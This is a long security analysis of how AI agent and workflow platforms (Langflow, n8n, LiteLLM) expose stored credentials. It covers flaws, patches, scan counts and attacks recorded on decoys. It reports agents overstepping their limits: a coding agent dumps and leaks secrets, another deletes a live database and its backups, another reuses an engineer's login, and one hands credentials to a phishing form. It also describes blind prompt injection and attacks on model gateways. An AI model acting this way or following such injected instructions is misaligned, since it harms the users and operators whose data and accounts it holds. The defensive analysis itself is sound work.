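An agent can also expose credentials while doing what its user asked. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from November 2026 in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords and tokens for human-resources systems. The assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Udinmwen adds that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, which would help explain the repetition.

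An agent that reads a file of passwords while looking for a setting often discloses them, because the platform sends what the agent has read to the model provider in the next request and may also log it. A person who glanced at the same file would usually do no harm. Two versions of AgentCore's kit logged every prompt and response in full, so anyone with permission to read the customer's logs could see them. AWS fixed this and told customers to delete sensitive material from their existing logs (AWS, 2026).

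Okta, which sells login systems, reported a more extreme disclosure in *Phishing the agent* (2026). In its test, a form on a mock website asked for an e-mail address, and the agent also supplied its password, an API key and a GitHub access token. The agent ran on an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety training, so the test is weak evidence about mainstream products.

Agents also misuse credentials without disclosing them. On 25 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the entire live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, along with the backups stored on the same volume. Zenity presents this as an incident that needed no attacker. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) relates a milder anecdote from the security vendor HYPR, in which an agent needed information about a company's cloud account and used an engineer's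 existing login to get it. The engineer had signed in for their own work, and the agent could use the login because it ran on the same laptop.

### Replacing a credential that nobody read

Suppose an employee outside the support team exploits a flaw in the shop's builder to run a workflow with the customer database's password. The builder sends the password only to the shop's own database server, so the employee reads customers' records but never sees the password. It is debatable whether the password is compromised, because it is still secret but the employee has had the access it was supposed to prevent.

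In this narrow case, the shop doesn't have to replace the password. A new password would lock out anyone with a copy of the old one, but the employee has no copy. Until the shop repairs the builder, the employee could use a new password through it just as they used the old one, and the repair ends their access whether or not the password changes. The shop therefore needs to repair the builder first, then check the database's logs to find out what the employee read or changed.

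Few real cases are so clear. If the employee could choose where the builder sent the credential, they may well have a copy, and the shop should replace it. OSV therefore advises operators affected by CVE-2026-33663 to replace any generic web credentials that the flaw may have exposed. For CVE-2026-54307, Corgea's *n8n* recommends checking shared workflows for unexpected credentials and recent changes, but doesn't discuss replacing credentials. An operator who finds such a change and can't tell where the secret went would be wise to replace it too. Replacing one database password takes little work compared with the four weeks that the Ministry of Justice spent replacing everything.

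Using a credential once can also give the outsider a new one. Someone who got a program to make one request with LiteLLM's administrator key could create a virtual key and keep it, so the shop would also have to find and cancel that key. After an attack through CVE-2026-54305, the shop instead has to reconnect the workflow to its own account, because the stored token belongs to the intruder's.

Prompt injection fits the test least well because no repair reliably closes the route. If a stranger's e-mail has made the agent forward messages, replacing the mailbox token won't stop the next such e-mail from doing the same. The shop would do better to change what the agent may do with the token.

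## Flaws in platforms that run code by design

Someone who can run a program inside a platform's server process can usually read the encryption key and take every stored credential. But running code on the company's server can also be legitimate, as when the shop's employee wrote six lines of Python to extract order numbers.

### Telling a feature from a flaw

Whether running code is a feature or a flaw depends on who can submit it, where it runs and what it can read there. The vendor's documentation and the operator's settings establish what to expect on each point. At the shop, for instance, only staff with editing rights should be able to submit code, and it should run in a sandbox where it can read the customer's message but not the encryption key. If the platform allows more than expected on any of these points, it has a flaw.

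If a flaw is defined as a broken vendor promise, a vendor that promises little will have few flaws. Langflow lets logged-in users run any Python they like, which Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a report for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, calls "remote code execution as a feature". Sunkavally doubts four earlier Langflow CVEs because they seem to assume that the attacker has a login or that the operator has turned logins off. n8n promises that the formulas users write can't reach the underlying server, so it counts as a serious flaw when a logged-in user breaks that limit, even though Langflow allows its users to do much the same. n8n's long list of sandbox escapes is therefore poor evidence that it is less safe than Langflow.

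The table groups the main flaws by the part of the test that failed. The scores use two versions of CVSS, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

| Flaw | What failed | Access the attacker needed | What the attacker could read | Severity | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Who may submit code | None | Everything open to the server process | 9.8 | 1.3.0 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Who may submit code | None | Everything open to the server process | 9.3 | 1.9.0 |
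| Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | Who may submit code | A logged-in user had to open a malicious web page | Everything open to the server process | 9.4 | 1.7.0 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Who may submit code | Any valid key for the gateway | Everything open to the gateway process | 8.7 | 1.83.7 |
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | Where code runs | Login with the right to edit workflows | Everything open to the n8n process | 9.9 | 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 |
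| n8n, CVE-2025-68668 | Where code runs | Login with the right to edit workflows | Everything open to the n8n process | 9.9 | 2.0.0 |
| n8n, CVE-2026-25049 | Where code runs | Login with the right to edit workflows | Everything open to the n8n process | 9.4 | 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.2 |
| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 | What the platform's own code reads for a stranger | None, if a certain kind of form was active | Files on the server | 10 | 1.121.0 |
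| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | What the platform's own code reads for a stranger | None | The gateway's database | 9.3 | 1.83.7 |

### Langflow's missing login checks

Langflow's server has a function that checks the code of custom components. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could call this function without logging in. Python evaluates some parts of a function definition as soon as it reads them, even if the function itself never runs. The check relied on definitions being harmless to process, so it could run a stranger's program. Sunkavally's test, on a server with login enabled, returned the superuser's name and password. An intruder could take over the server and reach any data source connected to it, according to Horizon3.ai's *H3-2025-0025*.

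Langflow took twenty months to repair this flaw after it was first reported. Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* traces the history to July 2023, when a GitHub user first reported that strangers could run code through the checker. In November 2024 a contributor proposed a repair, but it was not adopted because it would have broken existing features. Horizon3.ai reported a second way to exploit the same function in February 2025, and Langflow released the repaired version on 31 March.

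MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public CVE list, classes it as missing authentication, and Langflow repaired it on that basis. Version 1.3.0 requires a login before it checks any code, but the code still runs in the server process without a sandbox. A sandbox around the checker alone would have stopped very little, because every logged-in user could already run code on the server by writing a component. Sunkavally notes that an ordinary user could still become a superuser by exploiting the checker, but could also do so without it, and wonders why Langflow distinguishes between the two kinds of user at all.

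The repair relied on a login check in front of every route to the code, but one route deliberately had none. Langflow lets users publish workflows that visitors can run without an account. The function that runs these public workflows should have used only the version stored in the database. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), it also accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor, including any Python inside it, and ran that without a sandbox.

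The researcher Aviral Srivastava reported the newer flaw on 26 February 2026, a year after Horizon3.ai's report, and told The Hacker News that both flaws end in the same instruction to execute code. A login check could not fix the newer flaw without abolishing public workflows. Srivastava's remedy was to stop accepting workflows from visitors and have the server run only those the owner has stored. This fixes the flaw, but it again restricts only who may submit code, not where the code runs.

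Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw within 20 hours of its publication. The Hacker News reported in March that an early development build of 1.9.0 contained the fix, but NVD lists several later development builds as vulnerable. Anyone who installed one of those builds should upgrade to the final 1.9.0 release or later.

### Borrowing a logged-in user's session

CVE-2025-34291 instead let attackers get around the login check by using somebody else's login. Browsers keep a small record called a cookie for each website and attach it to requests so that the site can recognise a user who has already signed in. Browsers also normally stop one website from reading what another returns to a signed-in visitor, but Langflow's default settings let any website read what Langflow returned.

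That alone did little harm, since browsers would not send Langflow's main login cookie with requests from other sites. But browsers did send a second cookie, valid for up to a week, that Langflow used to renew logins. Langflow did not check whether a renewal request came from its own pages. If a signed-in user opened a malicious page, the page could therefore obtain a fresh login as that user and use it to reach the code checker, which Langflow had put behind a login a few months earlier. NVD's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail* treats the combination as one flaw, affecting versions up to 1.6.9.

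A firewall gives little protection here, because the request comes from the victim's browser, which is inside the company's network. Obsidian Security, which found the flaw and sells protection for business software, also points out that an intruder who reaches this stage can easily decrypt the credentials that Langflow stores.

Obsidian Security reported the problem on 29 July 2025. Langflow changed its code the same day, but the change did not affect the cookie. Version 1.6.0, released in September, let operators tighten the cross-site settings but kept the unsafe defaults. When Obsidian published its findings on 5 December, a fresh installation of the latest release was still vulnerable. Obsidian suspects that Langflow hesitated because stricter defaults might break installations whose visual editor and server run at separate addresses. If so, the reason was similar to that in 2024, when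 an earlier fix failed because it would have broken features. Corgea lists 1.7.0 as the first fixed version.

### Sandboxes that n8n's users could leave

n8n users can type formulas, called expressions, into the fields of a workflow. The shop might use one to put the customer's name in a subject line. Expressions are written in JavaScript. Before evaluating one, n8n rewrites the names in it so that they refer to the workflow's data and not to the server's functions. The expression then runs in the same process that holds the encryption key, so only this rewriting prevents it from reaching every credential on the installation.

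CVE-2025-68613, published in December 2025, let attackers get past that barrier. NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* attributes the flaw, in general terms, to insufficient isolation of expressions from the program that runs them. The attacker had to be logged in and able to edit workflows. The flaw matters a great deal on a shared server, where an employee allowed to use one credential could take all of them. It adds little risk on a server with a single user, because that user can already reach the credentials in other ways.

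Scorers disagree about how severe this flaw is. n8n's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-v98v-ff95-f3cp* (2025), gives a score of 9.9. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025) gives 10, and *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, reports an NVD score of 8.8. The difference between 8.8 and 9.9 probably reflects different judgements of how far the damage could spread. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw like this gets 8.8 if the damage stays inside the vulnerable program and 9.9 if it extends to other systems. The 9.9 score is more realistic for a program that stores the credentials of many other systems.

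n8n repaired the flaw by adding safeguards to the evaluation of expressions. Users soon found ways around them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1470* (2026) records another escape in late January, and n8n's *Security Advisory* on CVE-2026-25049, from February, speaks of "additional exploits" following the December repair. MITRE's *n8n Has an Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE* (2026) again gives the right to edit workflows as the only access needed. More escapes came later.

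| Published in 2026 | Later flaw in n8n's expressions | Severity | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | CVE-2026-27577 | 9.4 | 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1 |
| 22 July | CVE-2026-65591 | 8.9 | 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1 |
| 22 July | GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m | 8.7 | 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 |
| 3 September | CVE-2026-85165 | 7.2 | 2.36.2 |
| 8 September | CVE-2026-86076 | 8.7 | 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2 |
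| 8 September | CVE-2026-86083 | 7.7 | 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2 |

Operators needed n8n version 2.31.5 to fix both flaws of 22 July. Anyone who read only *CVE-2026-65591* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and installed version 2.30.1 was still exposed to the other flaw.

The security firm Security Joes found that other flaw by testing whether the February repair was complete. JavaScript offers many ways to write the same thing, and the rewriting has to recognise every one that could lead to a server function. The Hacker News (2026) reports that n8n had overlooked one way of writing a function and that a later check also had a gap. The attack needed both gaps, and n8n's tests covered neither. The Hacker News confirmed the first gap by comparing the source code before and after the repair, but it did not independently confirm the full attack. Security Joes had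 seen no attackers using it.

This pattern is likely to continue as long as n8n relies on recognising dangerous expressions. n8n's newer expression engine, "vm", seems safer, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) states that the flaw it describes does not affect that engine. In July, though, the older engine was still the default, and n8n's advisory on CVE-2026-65591, as Corgea reproduces it, offered switching to "vm" only as a short-term measure that does not fully remove the risk. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) states that the other flaw of that day could also run code in the browser of a colleague who previewed the workflow, which could let an attacker act with the colleague's login.

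n8n's treatment of Python shows what a different kind of repair can do. Users who wanted Python used to get Pyodide, a version of the language that runs inside a JavaScript program. NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail* records that a user who could edit workflows was able to leave this sandbox and run commands with all the privileges of n8n. OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) gives it 9.9, as high as the expression flaw. n8n did not try to patch the old sandbox further. It had already built a separate program, a task runner, to execute users' Python, and Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* shows that this was an option from version 1.111.0 and became the default in 2.0.0.

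The newer arrangement has also had escapes. A bulletin that n8n published in February 2026 lists two critical ones, from the JavaScript task runner and the Python code block. Vulners' *CVE-2026-42234 n8n* describes a later Python escape that let a user run any code in the task runner's container, a closed-off environment with its own files. If the operator has kept the encryption key out of that container, the escape doesn't give the intruder access to the stored credentials. Unlike a better filter, which only makes an escape less likely, this isolation limits what escaped code can read.

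### A form that returned the server's files

Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-21858 without supplying any code. n8n can publish a web form that starts a workflow, and some of these workflows end by returning a file to the visitor. n8n did not properly check what kind of data a visitor had submitted, so it could treat the visitor's text as its own record of an uploaded file. The visitor could then read files on the server. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026) classes the flaw as improper input validation, scores it 10, and rates the harm to both the secrecy and the integrity of data as high.

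The score makes sense because one of those files holds n8n's encryption key by default, so an intruder who can read files may be able to decrypt every stored credential. Rapid7 explains that the intruder could also use the files to forge an administrator's login, and then exploit flaws that require one. An exploit published on the day of the announcement combined the form flaw with the expression flaw, CVE-2025-68613, to run code. An operator who delayed patching the expression flaw because all the staff were trustworthy was relying on the login check, which the form flaw allowed intruders to bypass.

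n8n's *Security Advisory* on the form flaw limits it to servers with an active workflow that begins with a form and ends by returning a file. n8n at first believed that the form also needed an upload field, but later corrected this, so some operators who had checked their forms and found nothing had to check again. For those who could not update, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026), an alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, suggested closing public access to forms or taking the server offline.

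n8n released the repair on 18 November 2025 and announced the flaw fifty days later, on 7 January. Its explanation was that customers needed time to update before attackers learned of the problem. This protected operators who install every update promptly. Those who update only for a stated reason didn't have one until January, and by then an exploit was available on the same day. Version 1.121.0, which repaired the form flaw, also still contained CVE-2025-68613, which n8n repaired in that series only with 1.121.1.

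In February n8n fixed a related flaw, CVE-2026-27493, in which n8n could evaluate a stranger's form input as an expression. Its advisory, which GitLab reproduces, rates the flaw High rather than the Critical its CVSS score would suggest, partly because an attacker would also need to escape the expression sandbox. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because n8n announced such an escape, CVE-2026-27577, in the same bulletin and fixed it in the same versions, so a server missing one fix would generally have lacked the other. n8n also argues, more convincingly, that hardly anyone would build a form with the fault the attack requires.

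### LiteLLM's key check and connection test

LiteLLM's flaws look more like those of ordinary web software, because it doesn't invite users to write programs as Langflow does. When an application sends the gateway a request, LiteLLM looks up the application's virtual key in its database using a query, a line of text in the database's own language. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that LiteLLM put the key it received directly into that text instead of passing it separately. A stranger could therefore submit a false key whose wording changed the query. This flaw in the function meant to keep strangers out is an example of SQL injection, one of the oldest kinds of flaw on the web.

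In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, an attacker could use the flaw to read the gateway's database and possibly change it. *Security Update*, by LiteLLM's heads, Dholakia and Jaffer, points out that the value of this access depended on the installation. This is one of the few flaws here against which LiteLLM's hashing and encryption offer real help, provided the intruder doesn't also get the encryption key. They don't protect the request logs, however. GitLab's entry is more worried in tone and warns of unauthorised access to the credentials the gateway manages. Dholakia and Jaffer advise operators whose gateway was open to untrusted networks to search their database records for signs of an attack.

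Version 1.83.7 also fixed CVE-2026-42271, which does involve running code. Some of the tools that LiteLLM reaches through MCP are programs that the gateway has to start on its own machine. An administrator can test the connection to such a tool before saving it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) describes how the test accepted a complete configuration, including the program to start, and started that program with the gateway's privileges. The test required a valid key, but not an administrator's. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) confirms that any authenticated user could start programs this way.

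For the shop, this would have undone the main benefit of virtual keys, which is that a thief who takes the builder's virtual key should only be able to spend its budget. On a vulnerable gateway, the thief could also have used the key to run a program beside the provider keys, extending the builder's blast radius to everything on the gateway. Forkast reports that LiteLLM's repair restricts the test to administrators. The gateway still starts whatever program an administrator names, which is reasonable for such a feature. But as with Langflow's repair in 2025, the change affects only who may submit code, and the code still runs in the same place.

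Attackers could even do without the virtual key. LiteLLM is built on Starlette, a free software package for web servers, which had a flaw in how it checked the server address named in a request (CVE-2026-48710). Horizon3.ai confirmed, in *LiteLLM Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Starlette Host Header Validation Bypass*, that the two flaws together let an attacker without a key run commands on the gateway. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) scores the LiteLLM flaw at 8.7, lower than the 9.3 that OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) gives the database flaw, partly because the attacker needs a key. The 8.7 covers the LiteLLM flaw alone, so it doesn't reflect the added risk of an older Starlette on the same machine. Starlette versions up to 1.0.0 are vulnerable, so operators have to check which version they run as well as checking LiteLLM.

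### Langflow's bulletins of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, IBM, which now publishes security bulletins for Langflow, disclosed 29 flaws in it. Corgea counts six as critical. Attackers can exploit three of those six without logging in. One lets them bypass authentication, another lets them run operating-system commands, and the third lets them run code through a code-generation feature. Several of the less severe flaws exposed other services' credentials in plain text when users shared or exported a workflow. Version 1.12.9 fixes all 29.

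The other three critical flaws require a login, and IBM scored each 9.9. Eighteen months earlier, Sunkavally had considered Langflow flaws of that sort questionable, since any logged-in user could run code anyway. One explanation for the change is that Langflow now lets operators reserve custom code for administrators, so a logged-in user may not be allowed to run it. CVE-2026-110196, scored 8.8, let other users get around that restriction. The low-scoring CVE-2026-18894 again concerns public workflows. A visitor can no longer replace the owner's code, but running the workflow still executes the owner's stored Python with the owner's rights.

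IBM's bulletins also show why no version named in this section should be treated as a safe place to stop upgrading. Langflow 1.9.0 fixed the public-workflow flaw of March 2026, but Corgea lists that version among those affected by the October flaws.

### Whether any of this is specific to AI

A sceptic could argue that nothing on this list is new. Missing login checks, SQL injection, careless handling of uploads and loose cross-site rules all affected web software long before language models. None of the nine flaws in the first table involved a model, and programmers already know how to prevent most of them. n8n is an automation tool that people also use without AI, and its expressions serve those customers too.

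A flaw in a feature built for AI can be an ordinary one. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85169*, from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, describes a September 2026 escape in the n8n feature that lets a model fill in a value for a workflow. The platform failed to check whether a name in an expression referred to the workflow's data, the same sort of oversight as in n8n's other expression flaws. The attacker was a user with the right to build workflows, and it made no difference whether a model was involved.

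The objection is right about the errors, but some of them are much harder to repair on these platforms. LiteLLM can stop a stranger from altering its database query by passing keys separately, without losing any functionality. Langflow can't remove the ability to run code without removing much of the product, so each repair can only change the limits on that ability, and two attempts to tighten them met resistance because they might break something customers use. The stored credentials also make each mistake more damaging. A flaw that lets strangers read files would be serious on any web server, but on n8n it can give them access to a company's accounts on every service it has connected. Neither problem is specific to AI, since both affect any software that runs its users' code and stores their secrets alongside it, including build servers.

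The problem specific to AI is that it can be hard to say who submitted the code. If an agent writes code after reading a customer's e-mail, the platform will record that a permitted agent submitted it, even though the customer's text may have determined what the code does. Three of Langflow's October flaws let an attacker run code through features that generate it, and one of the three flaws was in an assistant built into the product. AWS's advice to keep model-generated input away from AgentCore's package installer reflects the same difficulty. An operator who lets an agent run code therefore has to treat everyone whose text the agent reads as someone who may submit code.

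## What attackers have done to exposed platforms

An attacker on the internet can exploit most of these flaws only if the platform answers requests from outside the company. Some companies allow this so that an outside service can start their workflows, while others do it by accident, for instance when an employee puts a trial server online and forgets about it. Several organisations scan the internet for exposed platforms by sending requests to millions of addresses and examining the replies.

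### How many n8n servers can be reached

The best figures are for n8n, because the form flaw it announced on 7 January 2026 prompted several counts. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, estimated that it affected about 100,000 servers, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n*. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans for vulnerable machines and warns their owners, found more than 105,000 vulnerable installations out of over 230,000. Cybersecurity Dive reported that figure, a later Shadowserver estimate of about 59,500, and a count of more than 26,000 from Censys, a company that sells access to its scans.

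Censys's total of 26,512 comes from a published search for machines on which it recognised n8n and read a version number below 1.121.0, the first repaired version. The total leaves out vulnerable servers that don't reveal their version. Shadowserver counted installations it judged vulnerable, but Cybersecurity Dive does not explain how Shadowserver judged them or why the count fell 43% so quickly. Owners probably updated or disconnected many servers, though a fall that steep may also mean that Shadowserver corrected its method.

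None of these counts measures how many servers an attacker could have broken into. Rapid7 notes that only certain workflows with forms are vulnerable, and a scanner that reads version numbers can't detect which workflows a server runs.

Other counts from that winter measured different things. Underhill (2025), in *103K n8n Automation Instances at Risk From RCE Flaw*, reported that over 103,000 instances were at risk from CVE-2025-68613, an expression flaw that an attacker can exploit only after logging in. Anti-Abuse later reported Shadowserver's count of servers that were still unpatched. In March the security company Intel 471 searched Shodan for n8n servers, apparently of any version, and published the result in *CVE-2025-68613* (2026).

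| Date in 2026 | Who counted | n8n servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Shadowserver | More than 105,000, later about 59,500 | Installations judged vulnerable to the form flaw |
| January | Censys | 26,512 | Machines showing a version below 1.121.0 |
| Early February | Shadowserver | More than 24,700 | Installations without the repair for the expression flaw |
| 16 March | Intel 471, using Shodan | 71,537 | Reachable installations |

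Shadowserver's January and February figures cover different flaws, but n8n fixed both in nearly the same versions, so the two groups of outdated servers should largely overlap. If Shadowserver used the same counting method both times, owners updated or removed more than half of the 59,500 servers within about a month and left more than 24,000 online without the update.

### From advisory to first attack

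Sysdig, which sells security software for cloud systems, set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the advisory for CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in public workflows. The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and the first attempt on a decoy came about 20 hours later, at 16:04 the next day. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) notes that no exploit was publicly available on GitHub yet, so the attackers probably built theirs from the advisory's text. The decoys weren't running for the first few hours, and attackers may have tried other servers sooner, so 20 hours is an upper limit on the time to the first attack.

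Six addresses sent exploits within 48 hours of the advisory, but there were probably fewer attackers. Four sent an identical test within 35 minutes of one another, and Sysdig thinks one operator ran all four. The other two used custom scripts and sent what they collected to the same server, so they may also have shared an operator. About 25 hours after the advisory, one of those two began copying the decoy's environment variables, then looked for databases and settings files and read the ones that held secrets. On a working Langflow server, the variables alone would typically include database passwords and keys for cloud and model providers.

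A month later, Sysdig recorded an attack on the database flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208. The first attempt came 36 hours and seven minutes after GitHub added the advisory to its global database, which feeds many automated warning tools (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-42208*). LiteLLM had already published the advisory on its own project page, so an attacker watching that page had more than five days to prepare.

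This intruder went straight to three database tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's environment settings, and ignored the tables of users and teams. The intruder knew how LiteLLM names its tables, which suggests they had read the published source code or had help from a language model. Clark saw no later use of any key and calls the episode "not a confirmed compromise".

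Zenity's decoys recorded attacks on several flaws within a day of the flaws' publication, according to Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*. The first publicly reported attacks on n8n's expression flaw came about four weeks after its advisory, perhaps because attackers needed a login. Intel 471 considers that a weak barrier, since attackers can guess or reuse passwords, register on servers with open sign-up, or get in through the form flaw.

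Sysdig cites a median of about 20 days for operators to install patches, which would leave a typical Langflow operator exposed for almost three weeks after the first attacks.

### What intruders looked for on decoys

Wiz ran decoys that imitated agent platforms, LangChain (a programming toolkit for agents), and several services that store data or run models. It describes three patterns of attack from 90 days of records but gives no totals, so the study doesn't show how common these attacks were.

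The clearest sign that intruders had studied the products is how they obtained LiteLLM's administrator key. No file on the decoy contained the key, so they read it from the running gateway's memory, which required knowing where LiteLLM keeps it. They also checked the usual locations of LiteLLM's settings files. On gateways that still had the default administrator key, they sent a question designed to reveal which model was answering, apparently to judge how valuable the access was. An intruder on a Langflow decoy hid a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses the server's processor to earn money, in a folder named like the one that Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code creates. Wiz acknowledges that this knowledge may belong to whoever wrote the tools rather than the person using them.

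Intruders also reached LiteLLM through its MCP functions. Some used CVE-2026-59822, an authentication flaw that Wiz had found earlier in the year, to pass off a made-up key as valid. Others used the connection test flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to start a miner, and made the test appear to succeed.

Wiz saw what it calls blind prompt injection on decoys running LangChain, Flowise and two other programs. The attackers could not see what the agent did, so they tried to make it run a command that would contact their server and confirm that the injection had worked. In successful sessions, they went on to deploy a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz did not capture the prompts but inferred them from the decoys' activity and published techniques, so its evidence for this pattern is weaker than its evidence about LiteLLM's keys.

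Zenity's decoy network includes gateways, agents, MCP servers and servers that run models, spread across several cloud providers and regions. The spread helps distinguish a scan of the whole internet from an attack on a chosen target. Zenity Labs says such decoys are difficult to build because they must permit enough that attackers don't soon recognise them, but not so much that attackers can use them to harm other people.

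Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Almost 3,000 attempts, from more than 20 addresses, abused a LiteLLM function for testing connections to providers. The attackers tried to make the gateway send its administrator key and provider keys to their servers, a confused deputy attack. Nearly 600 requests from eight addresses targeted CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in the LiteLLM feature that lets customers write their own checks on prompts and replies. These requests began within five days of the flaw's publication and progressed over six weeks from simple probes to attempts to run commands on the server.

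Automated tools inflate such totals by repeating the same attempts. The 3,000 attempts had a consistent structure and came from rotating addresses, so one operator could have made them all. Sysdig, Wiz and Zenity also sell protection against the attacks they record, which gives them a reason to publicise the most alarming ones. Misreporting is less likely, since all three saw intruders go after LiteLLM's keys on separately run decoys.

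### Intrusions into working platforms

Microsoft's August 2026 investigation is better evidence of harm because it concerns three working installations: a LiteLLM gateway, a Kestra workflow engine and RAGFlow. RAGFlow searches a company's documents for passages to give to a model, and it stores keys for model providers.

| Platform | Credentials the intruders collected | What else they did | How Microsoft thinks they got in |
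|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Provider keys, the administrator key, database credentials and virtual-key records | Installed a miner, removed rivals' miners and set up ways to return | High confidence in an attack on the exposed gateway, consistent with CVE-2026-42271 and the Starlette flaw |
| RAGFlow | Provider keys that users entered after the break-in | Changed RAGFlow's startup so that the theft continued after a restart | High confidence in an attack on the exposed application, low confidence about which flaw |
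| Kestra | Environment variables of other programs on the machine | Installed a miner, collected more data and stored it inside Kestra | High confidence in CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that bypasses the login |

On the LiteLLM gateway, the intruders first read the environment variables. They then used the database credentials they found there to copy the gateway's model settings and virtual-key records.

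The RAGFlow intruders added code that copied each provider key as somebody typed it in. The usual response to a stolen key is to replace it, but a company that noticed misuse of its OpenAI key and entered a new one would have exposed the new one too, unless it had first removed the code.

The intruders could reach far beyond Kestra because it had access to the controls of Docker, the software that ran the machine's containers. They could use those controls to inspect the settings of other containers, where operators often keep cloud keys and database passwords. Microsoft attributes the break-in to CVE-2026-49869 with high confidence in its detailed account, but mentions the flaw only as relevant context in its summary.

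Two of the three intrusions involved mining, as did much of the activity on Wiz's decoys. Mining can earn money on any server with a fast enough processor, so some intruders would probably have attacked these machines even if the machines had held no credentials. But the LiteLLM intruders collected keys before they installed a miner, and Microsoft found no miner on RAGFlow. Mining is also easier to notice than key theft because it keeps the processor busy, so mining may be overrepresented among known cases.

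On 1 July 2026, Sysdig reported an attack that destroyed a company's data. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes how the attacker entered an exposed Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, a missing login check that Langflow had fixed in March 2025. The attacker collected provider keys, cloud credentials and the contents of Langflow's database, then moved on to a separate production database server. There they encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. Clark found that the attacker's program never saved or sent the decryption key, so paying the ransom would probably not have recovered the data.

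It is uncertain whether credentials from an agent platform made this attack possible. The Langflow server was probably a Sysdig decoy, since Clark mentions text planted for the attacker to find. The attacker entered the production database with an administrator's password, but Sysdig does not know where the password came from.

Clark concludes that a language model carried out the whole operation. The attacker's code contained running explanations of its purpose, and the attacker correctly fixed one failed login within 31 seconds. This is good evidence that a model wrote and adjusted the code, but a person may have chosen the target or supplied the password.

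### Free and resold access to models

An intruder who reaches a model gateway can also use its models at the owner's expense, which security companies call LLMjacking. If the gateway has no login, or still has its default administrator key, anyone who can reach it can send requests through it without stealing a provider's key, and replacing the provider's key doesn't stop them.

Zenity's decoys caught several people doing this. One group ran five agents through an exposed server after using up its own paid credit, and its error logs showed that it had made the server a backup for its regular providers. Another intruder used a decoy to run Strix, an autonomous program for testing defences, against a French shop's live website. Its instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. If the decoy had been a real gateway, its owner would have paid for the attack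 and might have had to explain it to the model provider.

Other attackers sell the access. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a network of machines that scanned for exposed model servers and MCP servers. A second group tested the servers, on average two to eight hours after public scanning activity. A connected marketplace offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

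Cohen and Fogel, who work for Pillar Security, another seller of protection for AI systems, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on their decoys. The fuller version of their report attributes the sessions to several attackers over 40 days, and by late January a separate search for MCP servers made up 60% of the traffic, so the total doesn't measure how much business the marketplace did. Many of the targets they list run models on their own hardware and may not hold any provider's key. The study is therefore better evidence of a market for stolen computing than of thefts from gateways.

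*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google's researchers saw attackers take API credentials and run unauthorised AI work in victims' cloud accounts. The researchers suspect that one group with links to China broke into cloud accounts to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and so hid its activity from model providers. Google's findings cover AI systems generally, so they don't show how many of the credentials came from agent platforms.

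### Attribution

The best-supported accusation is against MuddyWater, an espionage group that researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry. In March 2026 the research group Ctrl-Alt-Intel reported that MuddyWater had entered target networks through Langflow's cross-site flaw, CVE-2025-34291. The Hacker News (2026) mentioned this report when CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue. According to SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), the investigators found servers that the group had left exposed, which revealed its tools, methods and targets. An attacker's own files are strong evidence of what it did, but the investigators still had to judge whose servers these were.

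*Extensive MuddyWater-Like Attack Campaign Against Middle Eastern Critical Infrastructure Detailed* relays a separate analysis by the company Oasis Security. The attackers scanned more than 12,000 systems, then broke into a selected few using five flaws, including the same Langflow flaw and n8n's expression flaw. Oasis Security links them to MuddyWater because their tactics are similar, but other groups could copy those tactics. The two investigations name several of the same countries and may describe one campaign, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The article also dates the start of the campaign to February 2025, ten months before either flaw became public, so either the year is wrong or the attackers added those flaws later.

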